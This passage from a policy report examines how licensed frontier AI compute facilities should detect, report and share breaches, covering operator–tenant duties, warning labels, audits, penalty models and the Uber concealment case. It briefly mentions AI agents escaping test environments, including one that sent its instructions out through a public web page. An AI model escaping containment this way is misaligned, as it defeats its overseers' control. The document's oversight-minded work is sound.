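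In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would address part of the problem with a single entry point for reports. A company would file one report through a portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the portal would send it to the authorities responsible under NIS2, the data protection regulation, the rules for banks and several other laws. The portal does not appear to cover reports under the AI Act. The plan still seems to be a proposal, and ENISA would need time to build the portal even after the Parliament and the member states agreed on it.

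A shared portal lets companies file reports in one place, but they must still work out which laws apply and which deadline comes first. It also stores many victims' reports together, which makes it a target for attackers. A license could provide most of the benefit more simply by requiring the operator to report once, to the licensing authority, which would have to forward the relevant parts to the other agencies. This would save work only if the law states that the forwarded report satisfies the operator's duty to those agencies.

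### What operator and tenant owe each other

In a rented facility, the operator sees the traffic and the tenant knows what the files contain, so neither company sees the whole breach.

If only the operator or only the tenant has to report a breach to the authority, the delays add up. If the operator has 72 hours to tell the tenant, and the tenant then has 72 hours to tell the authority, six days could pass without anyone breaking a rule. Each company should therefore report what it sees to the authority by its own deadline, without waiting for the other. The authority can give an incident number to whichever company reports first, to share with the other, so that officials don't mistake two reports of one theft for two thefts.

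The operator should tell the tenant about a suspected breach within the same hour that it tells the authority. The notice should include which storage and accounts the intruder may have accessed, but nothing about other tenants. The operator should also preserve the tenant's traffic records. The tenant can then identify the files taken, which an evaluator needs to know in addition to the amount of data.

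Tenants can speed up reporting by marking in advance the storage that holds their most valuable weights. They don't have to name the model. The operator's staff would then know at once that traffic from that storage matters, even if the tenant's security team is asleep. Tenants should also tell the operator about large legitimate transfers beforehand, because an unannounced transfer looks much like a theft.

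The tenant has to warn the operator about stolen passwords, compromised accounts and agents that have escaped a test environment. The Medicare breach shows why the operator needs these warnings. The agent sent its instructions through a public web page, so the data center's operator would probably have seen nothing unusual. The evidence was in OpenAI's records of the run.

Some tenants will hesitate to share that much with an operator that competes with them. Google, for example, hosts Anthropic's models and develops its own. A tenant could give the full details to the authority and tell the operator only what it needs to know to protect its machines.

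Enforcing these duties against the tenant is harder because the tenant doesn't hold the license. The license can require the operator to put the duties into its contracts, but an operator will be reluctant to evict its largest customer over a late notice. It would be better for a statute to bind large AI developers directly, as the FRONTIER Act would, and to set the same reporting deadline as the license. That bill would also impose penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues.

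Sometimes the tenant is the suspect. It may be renting chips for a company that export controls exclude, or one of its managers may be stealing the weights. US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury and may not tell the customer about the report. A license could similarly let the authority order the operator not to tell the tenant about a report for a limited time. Without such an order, the operator should have to tell the tenant, because the tenant is far more often the victim than the culprit.

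## How can other operators be warned without exposing the victim?

The licensing authority can usually protect other operators by passing on the technical part of a breach report and leaving out the account of what happened to the victim. This works less well when only two or three operators use the affected equipment, because each of them can guess who the victim is. US programs for sharing this kind of data have a mixed record, mostly because few companies contribute and the data often come without enough explanation.

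### What a warning can give away

A warning from one victim can protect thousands of others. In December 2020 the security company FireEye announced that intruders had stolen its hacking tools, and it published ways to detect those tools. Five days later it described the tampered SolarWinds update that had let the intruders in. Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers had installed it, including federal agencies that had noticed nothing. Frontier compute facilities also share suppliers of chips, firmware and management software.

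FireEye chose to identify itself. Most victims would rather not, and a careless warning can do several kinds of damage:

- It can identify the victim, whose tenants may then leave.
- It can reveal trade secrets. A rule for finding malware on a custom-built network switch tells competitors that the victim has such a switch.
- It can spoil an investigation. An intruder who is also inside a second facility may read the warning there and abandon the server that police are watching.
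- It can spread an unpatched flaw. In 2012 Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese security company, from a program that gives partners details of flaws before the patches come out. Attack code for a Windows flaw had leaked, and Microsoft concluded that the company had broken its confidentiality agreement.

Removing the victim's name from a warning does little to hide its identity in a small industry. Suppose a country has ten operators, and four of them use the remote controller that a warning describes. A recipient that uses the controller knows it isn't the victim, so only three candidates remain. If the warning adds that the intruder copied files from a newly built cluster, there may be only one. If only two operators use the controller, the one that wasn't breached can identify the victim immediately.

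The authority can make the victim harder to guess by also sending warnings about flaws that researchers and intelligence agencies find, since these can look the same as warnings that come from breaches. If three in four warnings came from such sources, a recipient in the example should put the chance that a particular competitor had been breached at one in twelve instead of one in three. Before sending a warning, the authority should also check how many operators fit each detail, and drop details that fit only one or two unless defenders need them.

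### Indicators without a story

The least revealing warning is a list of technical indicators, such as the network addresses an intruder used and the fingerprints of the intruder's files. Other operators can search their own records for these without knowing which facility they came from.

Indicators also go out of date quickly. An intruder can rent a new address in minutes, and changing one byte of a file changes its fingerprint. A description of the intruder's behavior, such as entering through the controllers and then opening the storage that holds saved models, stays useful for longer. But it also reveals more about the victim's network, so the authority has to trade off usefulness against secrecy.

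The largest US experiment with bare indicators has had disappointing results. Since 2016 CISA has run Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes indicators between computers. Nextgov reported in 2018 that only six organizations outside the federal government were contributing indicators, although many more were receiving them. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found in a 2022 audit that most of the indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. In a 2024 audit he found that the number of participants had fallen by more than half between 2020 and 2022, and the number of indicators by 93 percent. CISA blamed much of the decline on one federal agency that stopped contributing over security concerns, which suggests that the service had few active contributors even before then.

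Lists of flaws have done better at warning operators without exposing victims. CISA keeps a public catalog of flaws that it knows attackers have used. In June 2025 it added a flaw in MegaRAC, firmware from the company AMI that several manufacturers build into their servers' remote controllers. The flaw let an attacker skip the login. CISA's entry named the product and gave federal agencies a deadline for fixing the flaw, but did not identify any victim. An AI facility could suffer this kind of attack, and a warning to other operators would need no more detail than CISA's entry gave.

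### Labels that limit who may read a warning

When a warning has to include more detail, the sender can limit its audience. Security teams around the world do this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organization who need it |
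| Amber | The same people, and clients of the organization who need it |
| Green | The wider security community, but not public channels |
| Clear | Anyone |

A data center's clients are its tenants, so an operator that received a warning marked Amber could pass it to an AI developer that competes with the victim's tenant. Amber+Strict would prevent that, but tenants could not check their own accounts for the same intruder. The authority could solve this by writing a separate, shorter notice for tenants.

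The labels are a convention, and a recipient that ignores them usually risks only its reputation and its place on the mailing list. A facility license could prohibit sharing a warning more widely than its label allows. That would deter companies from leaking, and giving each recipient slightly different wording would help identify any that did.

Some warnings can be made public. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory on distillation that described the signs of an attack and named six Chinese companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. The advisory also identified the American developers by naming the models those companies had copied from. Anthropic had already made its accusations public, so it had little left to protect. The three agencies asked AI companies to start comparing what they see across model providers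 and cloud platforms, which suggests the agencies considered existing sharing inadequate.

### Sharing centers for AI

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a membership organization that collects warnings from companies, usually in one industry, and sends them to its other members. The first ISACs were set up in response to a 1998 presidential directive. A member can often submit a report anonymously or have the center's staff remove its name, though the staff may still know who sent it and other members may guess. Members also have to trust one another, which is harder among ten fierce competitors than among the thousands of banks in the financial sector's ISAC.

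The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which would be the first such center not tied to a particular sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the White House cyber office. Six months later, CISA official Nick Andersen described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and gave no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). There is no sign that the center has opened since.

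Warning other operators may not require a new center. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's information-sharing center, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the existing centers could share these warnings. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its argument is reasonable for attacks on ordinary servers and networks. The argument is weaker for stolen weights or escaped agents, which most IT-ISAC members have never had to deal with.

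In July 2026 the White House opened a separate channel, Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run by the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon. AI developers, cybersecurity companies and infrastructure operators use it to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, as CNN's Hadas Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. Advanced AI models now find so many flaws that companies risk duplicating each other's work. Gold Eagle checks the reports, removes duplicates and passes the flaws to the software's makers through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

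Gold Eagle does not take reports of active incidents, which companies should send through the usual channels. That division could suit a licensing authority well. The authority would keep the breach report and pass only the flaw to Gold Eagle, where it would join a long list of flaws that nobody had exploited. But the flaw might wait in a queue unless the authority marked it as urgent, which would hint that an attacker had used it.

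### Briefings for people with clearances

Intelligence agencies can brief employees who hold security clearances. This method reveals the least to the public and lets officials explain who is behind an attack. But an employee who learns in a briefing that a controller is unsafe can't tell the uncleared engineer who has to change it. Agencies partly solve this by splitting a document at a "tear line". The text below the line is unclassified, and the recipient may pass it on.

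S. 5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21, 2026, would test such briefings for AI. The bill would require the National Security Agency, which already has an AI Security Center, to start a pilot program within 180 days and run it for at least three years. The program would share intelligence on threats to the AI supply chain, including signs that someone has compromised the computers used for training. It could require participants to have staff with security clearances, but could not select participants in a way that gave one company an advantage over another.

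Companies that operate "critical enabling infrastructure" for AI, which probably includes data centers, could take part only if they provide their services to a federal agency. A facility with only private tenants would get no briefings, even if it held the same models.

### How aviation learns from anonymous reports

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

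The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. So in 1976 it handed the job to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes the event on a form with a detachable strip for contact details.
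2. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the person who wrote it.
3. They return the strip, remove names and other identifying details, and add the report to a public database.
4. If the event suggests an urgent hazard, they send an alert to the FAA and others who can fix it.

The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation another way, it will normally waive the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the person had no others in the previous five years.

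NASA's aviation safety reporting system has received more than two million reports, and NASA states that it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This is good evidence that people trust the system. It is harder to show how many crashes the reports have prevented. Since people choose what to report, the number of reports about a hazard also does not show how common it is.

Reports would be harder to anonymize in an AI version of the aviation system. A report from one of several hundred thousand American pilots stays anonymous once the name and flight number are removed, but a report about a cluster of 100,000 chips describes one of a few buildings. The system might work better for individual technicians than for companies. A technician who found that an alarm had been off for a month could tell a neutral body, which could include the lesson in a general warning. These reports should supplement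 the operator's own duty to report, because an authority can't send inspectors to a facility it can't identify.

### Delayed reports and a public database

Delaying publication also protects the victim, although it does not help operators whose controllers are vulnerable now. After a year, the manufacturer has usually fixed the flaw, the police no longer need secrecy, and rivals have less use for the details. An authority could then publish totals for the whole industry. Annual totals can still reveal too much if an industry has ten members and one theft, so the authority might combine several years or publish ranges.

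Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports so that no company suffers for looking for problems. That makes sense for periodic reports on minor failures. For a serious breach, it would defeat the purpose of a license, since the authority has to know which facility to inspect. Arnold and Llerena also want governments to have the power to pass warnings to vulnerable companies, which fits a license well.

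S. 5061 would create a public database of AI security and safety incidents. Companies, researchers and civil society groups could report confirmed or suspected incidents to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST would assign one number to all reports of the same incident, look for the causes, and publish a description that omits the names of those affected unless they agree to be named. The reports themselves would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

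The database would be useful to researchers but not to operators in an emergency. NIST would have a year to build it, and the bill sets no deadline for publishing an incident. Reporting would be voluntary. The bill's definition of a security incident centers on events that make it easier to extract information about an AI system or to manipulate it, so missing chips would not count. The section on the database keeps reports secret but doesn't forbid regulators to use them against the company that sent them, so a company that feared enforcement would have little reason to take part.

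### The 2015 Act and its expiry dates

Companies that warn one another run legal risks. A customer might sue over data in a shared log, or a prosecutor might see competitors exchanging information as a cartel. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes most of these risks for "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". It limits companies' liability for sharing them and exempts the sharing from antitrust law. It also exempts what companies send to the government from freedom-of-information requests and restricts how regulators can use it, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

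The act covers much of what a peer warning would contain, including the flaw and the intruder's addresses. It is much less likely to cover a photograph of a stranger in the server hall or the serial numbers of stolen chips. It was also written for voluntary sharing, so a legislature should not assume that it protects reports required by a license.

In early December 2026 the act was in force, but only until December 11. Its recent history is messy:

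- It expired on September 30, 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress revived it in November.
- It expired again on January 30, 2026, and President Trump signed a renewal four days later, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). That renewal reached back to the first expiry and ran to September 30, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains.
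- In September a stopgap law extended it to December 11.

The act may get another short extension. As the deadline approached, Congress had not agreed on spending totals and the White House had already sent its requests for the next stopgap, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend the act through 2035 and require the government to be able to share indicators in real time. Thirty-five business associations asked Congress on November 1 to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

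Some evidence suggests that the lapses did harm. Denis Calderone, an executive at the security company Suzu Labs, says some organizations stopped sharing entirely in 2025 until they knew the protections were back (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). He doesn't name them, and nobody seems to have measured how much sharing fell. But a company's lawyers would have had good reason to be cautious, since they could not know that Congress would later make the renewal retroactive.

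On November 12, the administration's AI task force discussed how infrastructure companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, and how to set national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A facility license could include its own protection for warnings between operators, so that the protection doesn't depend on the outcome of these discussions.

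### When do rivals share?

Legal protection lowers the cost of sharing, but a company may still prefer to listen and say nothing. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modeled two companies that each spend money on security and can pass on part of what they learn. A simplified version of their model is:

protection = own spending + *s* × the other company's spending

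Here *s* is the fraction of the other company's effort that reaches the first as useful information. If the other company shares nothing, *s* is zero. Suppose each company wants protection worth $30 million, and sharing passes on half the benefit. The table shows what each would spend.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A $20 million, B $20 million | A $30 million, B $15 million |
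| **A withholds** | A $15 million, B $30 million | A $30 million, B $30 million |

If both share, each needs to spend only $20 million, because 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 30. But if B shares, A can save another $5 million by withholding, because B then gets no help and has to spend the full $30 million, half of which benefits A. If B withholds, A spends $30 million whatever it does, so even a small cost of sharing is enough to make it withhold too. Both companies end up spending $30 million, although an agreement to share would have saved each a third.

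If companies must notify the authority, which then warns the others, they can no longer choose to withhold information. But according to the model, they would still spend less on their own security when they expect information from others. In the example, each would spend $20 million and rely on warnings for the rest. If the warnings came too late to be useful, both would be less secure than if they had never shared. A license should therefore require minimum protections that don't depend on warnings.

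Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful conclusion using a model in which companies also compete for customers, who prefer secure products. A company can lose some customers if the information it shares leaks, but better security increases demand and eases price competition. Under these assumptions, sharing and spending on security reinforce each other. Sharing is more valuable for larger companies and for those whose products are close substitutes.

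The models disagree mainly because Gal-Or and Ghose assume a company can gain from its rival's better security. That might be true of frontier compute facilities, whose operators are large and rent out similar chips. A major theft at one of them could bring stricter rules for all, so each has an interest in the others' defenses. But an operator with spare chips would profit if a rival's breach led tenants to look for another provider.

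Neither model has been tested on AI operators. The record of Automated Indicator Sharing looks more like the free-riding in the first model, since many companies received indicators and few contributed them. But some of those companies may have been sharing in private groups they trusted more, which the audits would not have counted.

### One firmware flaw over 90 days

Suppose ten operators hold licenses and four of them use the same remote controller. At 2 p.m. on a Monday, one of the four reasonably believes that an intruder has used an unknown flaw in the controller's firmware to copy part of a tenant's model. By 3 p.m. it has called the authority and the tenant. The authority knows from its inspections which other operators use the controller, and it calls all three that evening, without waiting for the 72-hour report.

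| Audience | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Site, suspected flaw, whether the intruder is still inside | Technical evidence, storage he reached, open questions | Full account, which it already has, and proof of repairs |
| Tenant | Storage and accounts at risk | Traffic records for its own files | Cause and repairs |
| Manufacturer | Controller model and evidence of the flaw, without the victim's name | Results of other operators' searches | Confirmation that the patch works |
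| Three operators with the controller | Settings to change, traces to search for | New indicators, tested workaround | Attack method and lessons, without the victim's name |
| Six other operators | Nothing | Intruder's behavior, in general terms | The same account as the other three |
| Public | Nothing | Workaround, if attacks are spreading | Description of the flaw and the patch |

The first message to the three operators doesn't mention a breach, so they could just as easily assume that a researcher found the flaw. The message is labeled Amber+Strict and asks all three to cut outside access to the controllers at the same hour, so that an intruder already in several facilities gets no warning. Each operator reports the results of its search by the next morning. The other six operators aren't told on the first day because they can't do anything about the flaw, and each additional recipient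 could leak the message.

By day 7 the authority faces a harder choice, because hospitals and banks probably use the same controller and don't know about the flaw. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives manufacturers 90 days before it publishes, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Publishing before there is a patch would show other attackers where to look, but staying silent would leave thousands of organizations exposed to the current attacker. If one of the three operators has found the same traces, the attacks are spreading and the first victim is harder to identify, so the authority should probably publish the workaround without explaining the flaw.

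The plan can fail if another law requires the victim to disclose the breach. If the victim has to announce it to investors in the first week, readers will connect the announcement with the workaround. The authority should ask on day 1 whether such an announcement is likely. It can then warn the other operators before the announcement appears, and ask the victim not to mention the controller in it.

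By day 90 the manufacturer has released a patch. Attackers can compare the old firmware with the new to find the flaw, so secrecy about it no longer protects anyone, and operators that haven't installed the patch are in more danger than before. The authority gives them a deadline for installing it and sends all ten operators an account of how the intruder moved and which alarm detected him. The account leaves out the date, the amount of data and the tenant. Competitors may still guess which operator was breached, but that guess is less useful to them three months later.

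## Will operators detect breaches and report them?

An operator can report only the breaches it knows about, so a reporting duty alone gives operators a reason not to look for them. A license can correct much of this by requiring monitoring. Getting operators to report what they find is harder, because an operator is better off hiding a breach unless hidden breaches often come out or the penalty is very large. Audits and protection for employees who speak up probably do more to get breaches reported than higher fines.

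### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) has some of the best recent figures on how long intruders go unnoticed. It covers the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident response company, investigated in 2025. The median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and in espionage cases it was 122 days. In 122 days, a thief could copy 1.3 terabytes at only one megabit per second, a rate that is very hard to notice in the traffic of a large data center.

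The true periods are probably longer, because Mandiant can count only intrusions that somebody found. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), an article on IBM's yearly study, gives a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. A few very long cases raise a mean much more than a median, so both sets of figures can be right.

Victims often learn of a breach from someone else. The victim found the first evidence in 52 percent of Mandiant's cases, an outsider told the victim in 34 percent, and the attacker did in 14 percent. Many of those attackers wanted a ransom. A spy who has copied a model's weights has no reason to announce it, so an operator with poor monitoring would depend on an outsider to notice.

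Some intruders go undetected until the evidence of how they got in has disappeared. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that preserves an attacker's access, went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days. A company that found such an intruder on day 393 would have lost the records of the first 303 days and might never learn whether the intruder had copied anything.

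### Requiring operators to look

A rule that requires operators to report breaches can put those that look for them at a disadvantage. Suppose two operators have equally weak defenses. One searches its records carefully and reports five breaches in a year. The other keeps few records and reports none. The first has to pay for five investigations and explain the breaches to its tenants, while the second looks safe. The CIRCIA proposal has this weakness because it doesn't require companies to create logs.

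A license should therefore set a minimum for what operators record. The most important records for detecting theft of weights are the volume and destination of outgoing traffic, every use of the management network, and every access to the storage that holds tenants' models. Operators can record all of this without reading tenants' data.

Operators should also monitor hypervisors, the software that divides a server among several users. Mandiant found that ordinary security tools often can't run on hypervisors, and that attackers have used hypervisors to copy a virtual machine's entire disk without logging in to the machine. A tenant attacked this way might see nothing unusual, so the operator's records could be the only evidence.

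Intruders also erase logs. Mandiant advises companies to send copies to a separate central store immediately, and to set an alarm for when a machine stops sending them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days. The two-year retention period suggested earlier for a license would cover even the average BRICKSTORM case. Assuming a facility produces a terabyte of logs a day, two years of logs would fill 730 terabytes, and storing them would cost little compared with 100,000 chips.

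Staff must also read the alerts promptly. Often one criminal group breaks in and another does the damage. The median time before the second group had access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. If an operator leaves a minor malware alert until the next morning, the second group may already have access. The license could require a person to examine any alert involving the management network or model storage within a set time.

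### When does reporting pay?

Some evidence suggests that companies hide breaches they know about. Bitdefender's *Why are so many security professionals keeping breaches quiet* (2026) describes a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals. About half said their organization had suffered a breach or security incident in the past year, and 55.2 percent of those said someone had asked them to keep a breach confidential when the company should have disclosed it. Bitdefender sells security products, respondents may have misjudged what the law required, and some who were asked to stay quiet may not have done so. Security Magazine's *Over 40% of cybersecurity teams told to keep breaches confidential* (2023) reports that in an earlier edition of the survey, 30 percent of all respondents said they had kept a breach quiet.

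A simple calculation shows why an operator might do so. Let *R* be the operator's cost of reporting, such as legal fees and lost customers (the first section's *c*). Let *q* be the chance that a concealed breach comes out anyway, and *P* the penalty for concealing it. If the breach comes out, the operator bears *R* as well as *P*. Reporting is therefore cheaper when:

*R* < *q* × (*R* + *P*)

Solving for the penalty gives:

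*P* > *R* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

If reporting costs $50 million and one concealed breach in five comes out, the penalty must exceed $200 million. The required penalty depends heavily on the chance of exposure:

| Chance that a concealed breach comes out | Penalty needed when reporting costs $50 million |
|---|---|
| 5% | $950 million |
| 10% | $450 million |
| 20% | $200 million |
| 50% | $50 million |
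| 80% | $12.5 million |

The FRONTIER Act caps fines at $1 million a day, and the AI Incident Reporting Act caps them at $2 million a day. An operator would have to conceal a breach for 200 days under the first bill, or 100 under the second, before the fines could reach $200 million. If the breach came out after 30 days of violation, the operator would owe at most $30 million or $60 million, respectively.

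Those are also maximums. The AI Incident Reporting Act requires officials to consider the company's culpability, its record and its efforts to comply, and regulators tend to use penalties sparingly, so most companies would expect to pay less.

Daily fines also make a late confession less attractive as time passes. After 100 days, an operator covered by a rule like the FRONTIER Act's could owe $100 million the moment it came forward. If it stayed silent, it would pay only if someone found out. A license could solve this by waiving most of the accumulated fine for an operator that confesses before anyone else discovers the breach.

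The calculation leaves out the many executives who would report a breach because the law requires it, or because they worry about what a thief might do with the model. But a license should also work for an operator that considers only its own costs.

### Laube and Böhme's model of audits

In the calculation above, *q* is simply given. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, modeled how a government can raise it through audits. An article of the same title followed in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* (2016). Their model has two identical companies and works like this:

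1. Each company decides how much to spend on security. Spending makes a breach less likely, but a breach at one company can spread to the other.
2. If a breach occurs, the company's own monitoring misses it 20 percent of the time.
3. A company that detects a breach decides whether to report it. A report costs the company something, but lets the authority help the other company protect itself.
4. The authority audits companies at random. An audit finds every unreported breach, and the company then pays a sanction in addition to the cost of disclosure.

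With *a* as the chance of an audit and this section's symbols for the costs, a company reports when:

*a* ≥ *R* ÷ (*R* + *P*)

This rearranges the earlier inequality, assuming that only an audit can reveal a concealed breach. If the penalty equals the cost of reporting, the authority must audit half of all companies. Laube and Böhme note that Germany had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees, so a law covering all of them would need over 40,000 audits.

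Frontier compute facilities are few enough to make this practical. If reporting costs $50 million and the penalty is $200 million, the required audit rate is 20 percent, or four of the 20 facilities in the earlier example.

But real audits miss some breaches, especially if an intruder has erased the logs. If audits found only half of concealed breaches, the authority would have to audit eight of the 20 facilities. If they found fewer than one in five, auditing every facility would not be enough.

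Audits in the model also cannot distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it, so both pay the sanction. Raising the sanction to save on audits would therefore hurt honest companies with imperfect monitoring, and could push them to spend more on security than the protection is worth.

It also means a reporting duty doesn't always give companies a reason to avoid detecting breaches. If the authority punishes every unreported breach it finds, companies risk punishment by not looking. In a companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), Laube and Böhme found that companies under such a duty may invest too much in detecting breaches and too little in preventing them. The incentive not to look is strongest when the law punishes only companies that knew about a breach.

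Laube and Böhme conclude that mandatory reporting helps most when reports cost companies little, breaches spread easily, monitoring misses few breaches, and the authority uses the reports well. Breaches probably spread fairly easily between frontier compute facilities because the facilities share suppliers. Nobody has shown that the authority would use their reports well, and Laube and Böhme call laws of this kind "questionable" without such evidence.

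But their model counts only the costs to companies, so it understates the public benefit of reporting stolen weights. It also excludes every other way a breach could be exposed. A former employee, a foreign police force or the thief may reveal it, and an operator can't be sure that none of them will.

### Can the authority act on what it learns?

A use protection, which prevents anyone from using an operator's report in a lawsuit, makes reporting cheaper. Suppose it lowers the operator's cost of reporting from $50 million to $30 million, while an operator caught hiding a breach still bears the full $50 million plus a penalty. If a hidden breach has a one-in-five chance of exposure, the penalty needs to exceed only $100 million to make reporting cheaper than hiding, since 0.2 × (50 + 100) = 30. Protecting operators that report can therefore replace a large part of the penalty needed to deter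 hiding.

Use protection should also improve the reports' content. An engineer who knows that a plaintiff's lawyer may read her account will write less about what went wrong, and her company's lawyers may delete much of the rest.

The case against use protection is that a licensing authority can't do its job if it isn't allowed to act on what operators report. An operator might report early and in great detail so that it could later argue that everything the authority knew came from the report.

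The AI Incident Reporting Act would limit this somewhat by leaving companies liable for facts that someone proves independently and by letting officials use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself. Both exceptions would belong in a license. But the first could lead to long disputes over what counts as independent proof at a facility that inspectors visit regularly, because they may find a neglected controller only after reading the report that mentions it.

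The most workable compromise is probably to let the authority use a report to send inspectors, order repairs and tighten the license conditions, but not to fine the operator for the breach. The authority also could not base such a fine on what inspectors found by following up the report, and courts could not admit the report in private lawsuits. The operator would lose this protection if it had already ignored an order to fix the same weakness or had lied in the report.

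Waiving fines for reported breaches gives up some deterrence, since an operator could neglect its security and then avoid a fine by reporting the resulting breach. The authority can make up for that by fining operators when routine inspections find missing protections, whether or not a breach has happened. These fines encourage good security without discouraging operators from reporting breaches, as long as the authority schedules inspections independently of reports.

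### Suspension and the price of honesty

The threat of suspension can deter operators from reporting breaches. A facility with 100,000 chips rented at $2 an hour earns $4.8 million a day, so a 30-day suspension would cost it $144 million in revenue. If the operator thinks a report has a 10 percent chance of leading to such a suspension, its expected cost of reporting rises by $14.4 million. In the main example, the penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile rises from $200 million to about $258 million.

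A fine for the breach has the same effect. If a concealed breach has a one-in-five chance of exposure, each dollar an operator is fined for a breach it reports adds four dollars to the penalty needed to deter concealment. An authority that wants reports should therefore punish concealment far more heavily than the breach itself.

The authority will still sometimes have to stop work at a facility, for example when an intruder controls the machines that are training a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. A license could similarly allow a safety stop that ends when the operator has fixed the problem and doesn't count as a finding of fault. The authority would reserve suspension as a punishment for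 operators that hide breaches or refuse to fix them. The CDC imposed this kind of suspension on Texas A&M's research over missing reports.

| What the operator did | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Reported on time | Repair orders; no fine for the breach |
| Reported late, before anyone else found out | Reduced fine for lateness |
| Missed the breach although the required monitoring worked | Repair orders |
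| Missed the breach because the required monitoring was off | Fine for the monitoring failure |
| Knew of the breach and hid it | Largest fine; possible suspension; personal liability for whoever decided |

The distinction between the last two rows matters most, and it depends on proof of what people at the company knew.

### Uber's hidden breach

In November 2016, hackers told Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, that they had broken into the company's data. They had copied records on 57 million passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the agency under oath ten days before.

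Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which normally rewards researchers who find flaws. The hackers signed agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the FTC about the breach. Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, disclosed the breach that November and fired Sullivan.

In 2018 Uber paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

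The breach stayed secret for a year and came out because the leadership changed. It might have been much less likely to come out if the old management had stayed. Concealment also hurt others. Prosecutors said the hackers went on to break into other technology companies, and a prompt report might have led the police to them sooner.

Sullivan's conviction is an important precedent because it punished the person who made the choice. A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but an executive who faces a criminal record will weigh the decision differently. But the conviction depended on an open federal investigation that he could obstruct. Without one, an executive might have escaped the obstruction charge. Under a license, every operator would always have a duty to report to the authority, whether or not an investigation was open.

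Personal liability can also fall on the wrong person. Prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive in 2016, although evidence at the trial indicated he knew about the payment. If a license names one officer who must report, that officer needs the right to call the authority without anyone's permission. Liability should extend to anyone who orders the officer to keep quiet. Otherwise the company could give the job to a junior manager and let them take the blame.

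### Audits, tests and whistleblowers

Regular audits can more easily test whether an operator would notice a breach than find one that happened long ago. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer or be paid based on the result. But these audits would test whether the developer follows its own safety framework, and the Act would not require anyone to search for unreported breaches. Facility auditors should compare outgoing traffic with the transfers tenants announced and ask the operator to explain any differences.

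Mandiant advises companies to hire testers who imitate real attackers, and to time how long the security team takes to respond. A licensing authority could use the same method to test reporting. Testers would copy a large, harmless file out of the facility, with only one or two executives aware of the test, and wait for the operator to report the theft. If no alarm went off, the monitoring failed. If an analyst recognized the theft but no one told the authority, the reporting failed. The test would let the authority distinguish between these two failures, which the audits in Laube and Böhme's model can't do.

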